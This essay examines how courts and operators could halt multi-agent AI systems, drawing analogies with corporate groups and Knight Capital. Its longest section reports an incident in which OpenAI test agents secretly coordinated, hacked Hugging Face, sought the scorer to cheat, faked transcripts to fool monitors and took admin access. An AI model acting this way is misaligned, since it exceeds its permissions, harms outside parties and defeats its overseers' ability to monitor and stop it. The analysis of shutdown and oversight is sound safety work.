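Ordering the provider to stop a system works only while the system runs on machines whose owners the authorities can identify and compel. The developer of an open-weight model has published the files needed to run it, so anyone with suitable hardware can do so. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest failure rate on Terminal-Bench, is open-weight. Its developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and the owners of those computers may live in a country that ignores the order.

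A copy on a hijacked computer would be even harder to stop by court order. The computer's owner would probably be happy to switch it off, but Rule 65 binds only people who actually know about the order, and nobody can notify an owner they haven't found. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. If such copies spread across thousands of private machines, each machine would have a human owner nearby, but a court might not know where to send any of the orders.

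### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties and designing them to obey those duties. They call an entity with duties a *legal actor*, even if it has no rights, and illustrate the idea with a knife. People normally blame the stabber, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the law might reasonably require it to do so.

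Law-following agents differ from "AI henchmen", which break the law for their users whenever they expect to get away with it. A henchman would weigh the risk an injunction poses to its user against the benefit of finishing the job, whereas a law-following agent would treat the injunction as a reason to stop. This difference matters because the threat of contempt would not deter an agent that has no money and cannot go to prison.

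In effect, every agent could receive the order to stop. An archivist that learned of an injunction against the migration could see that moving documents was part of the migration and stop, even if the lead agent told it to continue. Human agents are already in this position, since the law does not oblige them to follow unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack proof of being law-following, and that chips could be designed not to run them. If enough chips worked this way, they might stop some copies whose owners nobody could find.

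For simplicity, O'Keefe and colleagues assume one human and one agent, though they acknowledge that arrangements with sub-agents may be more common. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws were not designed for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, let alone for organisations of such agents. A sub-agent that sees only a small part of the job may honestly conclude that an injunction doesn't apply to it. A human employee can make the same mistake, but is more likely to know what the rest of the office is doing.

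The deletion script could not follow any law, so something capable of following the law would have to find and cancel it. The analyst's instruction is not a court order either, so a law-following agent would have a legal duty to obey her only if the law made it unlawful to keep working after the firm had withdrawn its permission.

If the proposal worked well, it would give judges a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, and they suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A mistaken order to stop raises the same concern, since it could halt useful agents everywhere within seconds. But a panel takes time to assemble, so in an emergency one judge would probably have to give the order and let the panel review it afterwards.

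## How fast can a company group change its shape, and how fast can an AI system?

A company group can change its members within a day, long before a court could decide which companies belonged to it, and an AI system can change its parts in seconds. These *reconfigurations*, in which parts join, leave or connect in a new way, complicate any order to halt because a list of the parts is accurate only for the moment when someone made it.

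### Forming, emptying and merging companies

A lawyer with the paperwork ready could set up a Delaware subsidiary in about an hour. The Delaware Division of Corporations charges an extra $1,000 to complete a filing within an hour of receiving it, or $500 for two hours, and takes one-hour requests until 9 p.m. The state's law on limited liability companies, reprinted in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), also allows for a 30-minute service at up to $7,500.

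A company can move money even faster. In late 2022 the supermarket chain Albertsons, which had agreed to merge with its rival Kroger, planned to pay its shareholders a special dividend. A court in Washington state blocked the payment until 4.30 pm on 19 December. Officials who opposed the dividend asked a federal appeal court for an emergency order, warning in their motion, published by Applied Antitrust (2022), that Albertsons would probably pay at 4.31.

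Merging two independent companies takes longer. According to the law firm Freshfields, American companies must notify the competition authorities of a large merger and then wait, normally for 30 calendar days, before completing it. The wait lets officials object while the companies are still separate. A group that only rearranges its own subsidiaries is generally exempt, even though those changes matter most to someone trying to work out what the group contains.

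### Two days in October 2021

A subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had sold Johnson's Baby Powder for over a century, along with Band-Aid plasters and Tylenol. Tens of thousands of people sued, many claiming that asbestos in the powder's talc had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer typically caused by asbestos. Justia's *In re: LTL Management LLC* (2023) explains that J&J wanted to put these claims through bankruptcy without putting the rest of the business through it too.

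Texas law offered a way to do this. In a *divisional merger*, one company splits into two new ones, which share out its assets and debts, and the original ceases to exist. Hunton's *Texas Divisive Mergers Remain Viable After Third Circuit Appellate Decision* sets out most of the steps:

1. The old subsidiary merged into a new Texas company.
2. That company split in two and disappeared. One half received nearly all the business. The other received the talc claims, $6 million in cash, some royalty income and a promise of funding from J&J and the first half.
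3. The half with the claims moved its registration to North Carolina and took the name LTL Management.
4. LTL filed for bankruptcy.

J&J created LTL on 12 October 2021, and LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later (Beckham, Grahmann and Chavez, 2021, *Texas Two Step*). Four other large companies had used the same manoeuvre. Maclay, a lawyer who criticised it in testimony to the US Senate, said all five had existed as Texas companies for "mere hours".

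A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. The bankruptcy court extended the pause to hundreds of others, including J&J, so the fastest halt in the affair applied to the plaintiffs. The bankruptcy case then moved to New Jersey, where a judge held a five-day trial and refused to dismiss it, according to World Law Group's *United States*.

On 30 January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, ordered the dismissal of LTL's bankruptcy case. It held that bankruptcy is for companies in financial distress and that LTL was not. Under the funding agreement LTL could call on about $61.5 billion, while the talc litigation had cost about $4.5 billion over the previous five years, according to Mondaq's *Put Down Your Fiddle*.

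J&J tried twice more.

| Bankruptcy | Company created | Filed | Court ordered dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, first case | 12 October 2021 | 14 October 2021 | 30 January 2023 |
| LTL, second case | Same company | April 2023 | July 2023 |
| Red River Talc | 19 August 2024 | 20 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 |

LTL filed its second case about two hours after a judge formally closed the first. The Red River dates come from ElevenFlo's *Red River Talc Bankruptcy*. Red River offered claimants about $10 billion, but Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) attributes the rejection to irregularities in the claimants' vote and to terms that would have protected companies outside the bankruptcy from claimants who had not agreed. Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced the same day that it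 would fight the claims in the ordinary courts. It calls the claims meritless and says it won 16 of 17 ovarian cancer trials over 11 years.

J&J finished its reorganisation in two days, and the first dismissal came more than fifteen months later, so the courts were over 200 times slower. J&J still lost that case and the next two. Slow courts therefore can't explain why the corporate-group analogy fails, because company law already operates with a gap in speed this large.

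The delay did less damage than it might have because few assets had moved out of the claimants' reach. J&J still owned the business, and a written agreement recorded who had promised to pay. When the judges ruled, claimants could resume their lawsuits against a company that still had the money. But the ruling may well have come too late for people with mesothelioma, who often live little more than a year after diagnosis.

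### Reversing a transfer years later

Courts also have more general ways to deal with a company that rearranges itself to avoid its debts. *Fraudulent-transfer law* lets creditors recover property that a debtor has moved out of their reach. If a trucking company owes $500,000 and sells its trucks to the owner's sister for $1, the creditors can ask a court to cancel the sale or make her pay what the trucks were worth. They need to prove either that the company meant to cheat them or that it received far too little when it could not pay its debts.

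Under the uniform law that most American states have adopted in some version, creditors normally have four years from a transfer to challenge it. If the fraud was deliberate, they also have one year from when they could reasonably have discovered it, even if the four years are over. Federal bankruptcy law has a separate rule for transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing.

The Texas statute preserves creditors' existing rights, including those under fraudulent-transfer law, as Haynes Boone's *Texas Two Step Creates Unique Restructuring Opportunity But Not Without Challenges* points out. Otherwise, the statute could have left creditors with no transfer to reverse, because it treats a company's division as taking place without "any transfer or assignment". In the bankruptcy of Bestwall, which the paper manufacturer Georgia-Pacific had created by the same method, a judge confirmed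 that creditors keep these rights. In a similar case, DBMP, another judge added that creditors would first need permission to bring the claim on the bankrupt company's behalf.

*Successor liability* makes a company answer for the debts of a business it has taken over. A company's debts usually don't pass to someone who buys its assets, but courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is really the old company under a new name. The nearest American example involving a divisional merger is Plastronics, which owed royalties to a man named Hwang and tried to escape the obligation by dividing itself. *Plastronics LTL and the Texas Two-Step*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Pillsbury, reports that the Federal Circuit upheld his damages award. It adds that other businesses had nevertheless succeeded in using divisional mergers to shield their money from creditors.

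English judges are more reluctant to help. After dismissing its general manager, Mr Creasey, Breachwood Welwyn stopped trading and passed its assets to a sister company, Breachwood Motors, which paid the other creditors but left nothing for him. A judge let him collect the £53,835 he was owed from Breachwood Motors, but the Court of Appeal later cast heavy doubt on the decision. Someone in his position would now probably ask a court to reverse the transfer under insolvency law.

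Courts can undo a merger between unrelated companies. JELD-WEN bought a competitor in 2012, and a customer challenged the purchase four years later. The trial court decided to unwind the merger and planned to auction the assets, according to Diaz (2021), a judge on the appeal court.

In all these cases the court could still find the property, or at least someone who could pay for the loss. Trucks stay in use for years, and a factory stays where it is. The analyst's deleted records would be lost permanently unless her firm had a backup. If it did, it could restore them the next day and take its time investigating. The analogy is weakest when an agent can cause harm that neither money nor a backup can repair.

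Successor liability does suggest a useful rule for naming the parts of an AI system in a shutdown order. Agents sometimes replace themselves during a long job. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes on a November 2026 event, describes a system in which a long-running agent passes its knowledge to a new one and then retires. An order that named only the retired agent would not cover its replacement. If the order also covered any agent that had taken over the first one's task or notes, the handover would make no legal difference, but somebody would still have to find the new agent before it finished the job.

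### Starting an agent

A new agent needs access to a model and usually a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which it can run code. The model is normally already running on the provider's servers, so most of the delay comes from starting the sandbox.

Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, found that a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready when the computer had to download all the software first, and between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds when it restored a saved snapshot with the necessary package already in memory. Some systems now start within milliseconds, according to *SpecBox* (2026), although connecting the agent to its outside tools still adds time.

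Copying an agent's unfinished work used to require the program it was using to save everything to disk and load it again. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, copied a live session of a chip-design program in 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5. The copy includes the running programs, their memory and their files. It initially shares most of its memory with the original and needs extra space only for what changes.

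Guo and colleagues built this software so that agents can try several approaches at once and go back if one fails. It would also complicate a halt, because it can move a running copy to another machine without interrupting it. It can also write an idle copy to disk to free memory, then resume it almost instantly. A copy stored this way, like the analyst's script waiting in the scheduler, might not appear on a list of running processes.

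The number of agents varies enormously between products:

- **Claude Code** runs up to 16 agents at once in a *dynamic workflow*, a script that the model writes to coordinate them. Users can raise this to 256, with a maximum of 1,000 over the whole run, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.
- **Agent Swarm**, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, runs up to 300 sub-agents at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. The limit was 100 when the product appeared in January 2026, as *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports.
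- **OpenAI's internal system** had nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours on a problem about the Euler equations of fluid flow, according to OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved the related Navier–Stokes problem, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

A limit on each agent can allow far more agents in total than it seems to. In the agent program OpenClaw, each agent can by default have five active sub-agents, and sub-agents can start others down to a fifth level. If every agent reached its limit, one lead agent would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents under it. OpenClaw also has a default limit of eight running sub-agents, but this doesn't prevent such a total because it applies separately to each agent that starts others. The user's computer or budget would probably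 reach its limit first.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

Suppose each agent starts a new one every ten minutes on average (an invented rate) and no agent ever ends. The rate *b* is then 0.1 per minute, and after *T* minutes the number of agents has grown by a factor of e^(*bT*), where e is about 2.718. A complete list made *T* minutes ago therefore covers a share e^(−*bT*) of the agents now running, which is about 90% after one minute but only 5% after thirty.

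The analyst starts with six agents, including the lead agent. At this rate there would be about 121 half an hour later, but her list would still have six names. By two in the morning there would be over four billion trillion, which no data centre could run, so the growth has to stop before then.

If the operator caps the number of agents running at once and no agent ends, coverage is always at least the number of agents on the list divided by the cap. For the analyst's list of six, the table compares Claude Code's default cap with the highest cap it allows.

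| Age of the list | No cap | Cap of 256 | Cap of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 22% | 38% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 2% | 38% |

The lower cap helps after about ten minutes, when the system reaches 16 agents and stops growing. The higher cap makes no difference for the first 37 minutes. With either cap, the analyst at least knows the largest number of agents she could have missed.

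A cap on the number of agents doesn't stop them from being replaced. A system might always have 16 agents, each of which hands over to a new one after ten minutes on average. A complete list would again cover only about 5% of the current agents after half an hour, even though the system had not grown. The operator would have to stop new agents from starting before making the list. The list might then come to include agents that had finished, but this does no harm.

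Many real systems would also be harder for the analyst to track than one that grows steadily. A workflow in Claude Code can start a batch of similar agents within seconds. If the lead agent started 16 helpers just after the analyst made a list containing only the lead agent, the list would almost immediately cover only one agent in 17, or about 6%.

### Which limits can an operator set?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI systems, like companies, face practical constraints. An AI system needs computing power, which Arbel and colleagues stress, as well as credentials and a model. The model is a large set of files that someone has to copy before it can run on new hardware. This is a good answer to the exponential formula, but the operator controls only some of these constraints.

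| Constraint | Who sets it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents at once | Usually the operator, up to a maximum in the software | Growth, but not replacement |
| Computing quota | The model or cloud provider; the operator can often choose a lower one | Everything on that account |
| Credentials | Whoever runs each service | Access to that service |
| Size of the model's files | The developer | Moving the model to new hardware |

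A model's file size doesn't always limit how fast an AI system can change its shape. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and stores most of them in four bits each. At roughly 500 gigabytes, it would take over an hour to download at one gigabit per second. Qwen 3.8 27B, the smallest model in the shutdown tests described earlier, would take under two minutes if compressed to the same degree. This delay matters if a model is trying to escape to a stranger's computer, but it doesn't slow the analyst's lead agent, which can start another sub-agent by sending a request to a provider that already has the model loaded.

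A run that has used up its quota can look stopped when it is only paused. Anthropic explains that if agents in an interactive Claude Code workflow reach a subscription's usage limit, they usually wait, and the run continues automatically shortly after the limit resets. An analyst who saw the agents stop at six o'clock might go home, and they could start work again at nine. Turning workflows off in the settings doesn't end a current run either, so she would need to stop the run itself. Claude Code then keeps the run on the screen while any agent's process is still alive, and a second stop command signals those processes again. Checking for live processes is a better test of whether a run has stopped than an acknowledged cancellation, at least for the processes the program tracks.

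Expiring credentials are a stronger constraint for services the firm controls. But agents that break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may gain credentials and processing power that their operator never granted and can't limit.

For ordinary work, a low cap on the number of agents may reduce performance less than operators expect. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained most from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

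Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the benefit of extra agents shrinks for one OpenAI model. His figures imply that ten times as many agents finish a job only about three to five times as fast, so a firm that cut its limit from 100 agents to 10 would wait perhaps three to five times as long. That delay may be reasonable for a database migration that has all night to run, in exchange for a list short enough to check.

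## What happened when OpenAI had to find and stop a group of its own agents?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined forces without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI built the models, ran the computers and started every agent. Even so, almost eleven days passed between the agents' first messages to one another and the alarm that set off OpenAI's response. The company then needed another ten days to find the last version of the model family that was mainly responsible.

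### Strangers on a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox, and intended them to have no contact with each other. Some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

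Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

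The group grew because agents came across the board and stayed; no agent had started the others. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. About ten hours after that message, the board's founder gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the most prominent coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted those assignments often passed work on. Out of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

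A list of which agent started which would not have identified the group at OpenAI. It would have shown that tens of thousands of agents had a common origin, but not which 1,200 were working together. Such a list would have worked for the analyst, because her lead agent started all her sub-agents.

Most of the agents on the board were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These 198 tasks, out of 898, accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed there, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents already had a way to work out the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

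### Eleven days to an alarm

The first messages appeared on 8 July, and by 11 July agents were taking data from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not yet determined which model was behind it. Hugging Face therefore could not send anyone a demand to stop.

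OpenAI was the right addressee but didn't know it. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network, which staff traced to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding the company's credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

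By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI's responders had not ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

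Hugging Face managed this without knowing what the agents were, how many there were or who owned them. This success supports the earlier suggestion that the analyst should make her old database read-only before trying to list the agents. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Agents were still running at OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

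OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call linked it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day new agents were exchanging messages again. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were using an earlier board, which probably made them more likely to think of exchanging messages. Erasing the old messages didn't remove that tendency, because it was in the model.

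### A boundary that kept widening

Once OpenAI began to stop things, it kept finding more that it wanted to include.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 UTC | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | The whole evaluation, and research agents' access to the package store |
| By 23 July | All reported work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
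| 29 July | One more *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model, from the same family |
| By 18 August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned training run, still on hold |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the August pauses, which were only partly related to these events. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a forthcoming model whose hacking abilities it thought might be critical. It paused that work as a precaution, not because it thought all of it belonged to the group that had attacked Hugging Face.

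The halts in July had two purposes. Those on 19 and 20 July stopped agents that were doing harm. The later ones removed models that might do the same again, so it hardly mattered whether a particular copy had seen the message board. A court can pursue these two purposes at different times, for example by freezing a company's money now and disqualifying its directors a year later, but OpenAI's responders had to do both within ten days.

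The checkpoint found on 29 July was little used, and OpenAI does not connect it with any harm. Finding it so late is still a bad sign for anyone who hopes to halt an AI system by working from a list. Staff had reported the family shut down by 23 July, and they were looking for versions of their own company's model on computers the company controlled.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders also shut down six *pods* (groups of running programs) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. These are the counterparts of the analyst's deletion script. If responders had stopped every agent but left the accounts in place, another agent could have used them.

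Something similar had already happened on 19 July, when agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model came from the same family as Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said Astra itself took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also stresses in its technical report that the two models had different *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

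OpenAI stopped every relative of the research model but did not hold Astra responsible for what one of Astra's relatives had done. These decisions are consistent enough, because a halt can include a relative that was not involved, even though some research is lost, but a statement about who did what should not include that relative.

### Which boundary would have worked?

Suppose that someone at OpenAI had noticed the attack at its height on 11 July and had to choose one boundary for the halt.

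| Boundary | Would have caught | Would have missed | Would have stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main coordinator and agents with work from it | Perhaps a third of the board | Much of the attack, which other agents led | Agents given harmless work |
| Everyone on the message board | Nearly all the attackers | Accounts and files left behind; agents about to join | About 500 agents that never joined the attack, though many were cheating |
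| All ExploitGym runs | Nearly all the attackers | Accounts and files left behind; the same model in other work | Tens of thousands of agents that never used the board |
| The research model | About 95% of the attackers | GPT-5.6 Sol agents; the different model active on 19 July | Other research with the model |
| Both models | Nearly all the attackers | The different model active on 19 July | GPT-5.6 Sol's paying customers |
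| Everything with access to the package store | The whole board | Programs already running on outside computers | Other research that needed software packages |
| Every agent trying to learn about the scorer | Nearly all the attackers, if someone could read their goals | The few with other motives | Agents that were curious but harmless |

OpenAI first stopped the whole evaluation, which looks like the best option. It didn't need to know which agents had communicated with each other, and stopping caused little disruption because nobody outside the company depended on the test. Few operators could stop tens of thousands of working agents with so little disruption.

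The boundary in the last row works better than one might expect. Arbel and colleagues had conceded that outsiders must guess an AI's goals from its behaviour, but OpenAI had records of these agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Nobody could have used this boundary on 11 July, because nobody was reading the agents' reasoning.

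OpenAI also had an advantage over the analyst because it developed the models, ran the agents and controlled the machines. Its responders could therefore order almost every halt themselves. The exceptions involved outside services. For example, the agents had taken over an application on the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face had to ask Modal to cut them off. Stopping a system spread across several companies would require many more such requests.

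### Would a court have treated them as one?

The veil-piercing factors are mixed here. An American judge looking for an agent that dominated the others would probably not find one. The coordinator was influential, but other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and agents often pursued conflicting aims. One complained on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI had launched them all, as a parent company sets up its subsidiaries, but it did not direct the attack.

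The evidence that the agents mixed their assets is much stronger. They shared stolen credentials, programs and research notes, and passed at least 5,000 files through the board in six days. Some agents also sacrificed their own interests for the group by agreeing to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. When one hesitated, another told it that its own chances were already spoiled and that the information could save hundreds. If directors ruined a company to help its sister companies, a court would have good reason to doubt that the companies were really separate.

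The attack would count as the injustice. An American court might well treat the 700 attackers as one body for the purpose of the attack and leave out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. The 500 or so that used it but stayed out of the attack would be a harder case. The claim would probably fail under the English evasion rule, because OpenAI had separated the agents for safety, not to escape a duty.

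The "active concert" wording of American injunctions may fit better than the corporate-group analogy, because a judge can apply it without finding a leader or deciding that the group is one entity. It would have covered most of the 700 agents once they knew of an order, but someone would have had to deliver the order to them.

In the analyst's example, it was easy to see which agent was in control because the lead agent had started everything else. At OpenAI, the sharing was visible first. Anyone who opened the package store three hours after the first message would have found 1,188 messages from 53 agents, but it took far longer to work out how they were controlled. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE", part of the coordinator's name, referred to a stage in some project. They learned that it was an agent only during their third visit to OpenAI, on 15 and 16 August, more than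 a month after the attack.

### Stop orders between agents

The agents developed their own ways of stopping one another. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO to block a proposal. These sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But in another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

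The agents also had trouble with forged orders. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off something it hadn't meant to. Others began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

No humans were part of this system. The search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person, and none that did. OpenAI describes some agents that refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. If 700 employees of a company had been involved, at least one would probably have told a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Company law relies on such people more than its rules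 suggest, since courts and regulators often learn of wrongdoing from insiders.

### What the records were worth

OpenAI recorded the agents' reasoning throughout, and it was often very frank. The company already used software to check such records for signs of misbehaviour in much of its other work, but it did not run this software on the ExploitGym evaluations, and nobody looked at the evidence, which existed from the first evening.

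OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would put the alarm on about 10 July, some nine days before the real one. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But it somewhat favors OpenAI, which improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. A group of agents that misbehaved in a new way might go undetected for longer.

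The records were also not entirely accurate. Some agents found ways to fake their transcripts to fool the scorer, making a command appear to do one thing while it did another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such faking in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but printed another. They found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

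OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI and contained the false outputs. Perhaps the company means that the logs also showed the agents preparing the fakes, so a careful reader could tell that the outputs were false. The fakes could still mislead a monitor that looked only at commands and their results.

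OpenAI saved the contents of the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they could not rule it out. This strengthens the case for analysts to rely on the database's own log and to keep a copy that agents cannot reach.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators needed three visits and six days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity on the board. The final set covered over 90%. Most transcripts had small gaps, and none included times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the date.

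The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to run AI agents that read it for them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they admit they might not have noticed if it had lied.

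Six days is much shorter than the twelve years American courts spent on one chemical plant, but the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several of its systems.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and all of the company's response. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The dates on which OpenAI stopped each part of the system therefore come from its own account. Anthropic has since said that its models also broke into real systems during evaluations, but the widening halt described here is one company's experience.

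### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and created a new administrator account. One of the agents solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began shutting down the evaluation.

OpenAI has since set a time limit for its most severe alerts. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had covered the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:00, before agents read the secrets at 14:43.

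The rule might have made an even bigger difference on 27 June. The staff on call that day confirmed that agents were using the package store in ways nobody had intended, but decided that the run could continue. Under the new rule, a confirmed severe alert is a reason to pause, and responders no longer have to predict how much harm the agents will do.

They would still have to decide what to pause. The rule refers to "the relevant activity", which on 27 June could have meant one run, the evaluation or everything connected to the store. OpenAI is building tools that can halt work across the company by type of job, type of agent or evaluation task. A responder could then choose from boundaries that engineers had prepared and tested, without first finding out which agents had been communicating with one another.

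The remaining delay comes from waiting for people to act. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it pages don't respond, and its long-term aim is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval. Automatic shutdown would have saved hours on 19 July, a Sunday.

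## Do rules for stopping AI halt first and settle the boundary afterwards?

Some rules do halt first, and the approach is older than AI agents. Stock-market regulators require brokers to have controls that can cut off a malfunctioning trading program before anyone has found the fault. A bill before the US Congress would let an official order an AI shutdown and hear the company's objections later. These rules still need a boundary, but only a crude one drawn in advance, such as everything a broker sends to the market or everything that runs on one model. Crude boundaries also stop harmless work, and most of the rules do little for the people who lose out as a result.

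### Cutting off a trading program

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software sent customers' orders to the stock market. In late July 2012 its staff installed new code incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function that nobody was supposed to use. The software could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them.

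Knight Capital kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the problem, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The firm would have lost much less if it had cut its connection to the market before looking for the faulty part.

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident, the *market access rule* of 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. The controls must address erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to its orders, so passing a limit did not stop any of them. It also had no adequate check just before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the software with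 those that had come in. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

A check at that point works regardless of how the trading system is built. It can compare 4 million outgoing orders with 212 incoming orders without identifying which program sent the outgoing ones.

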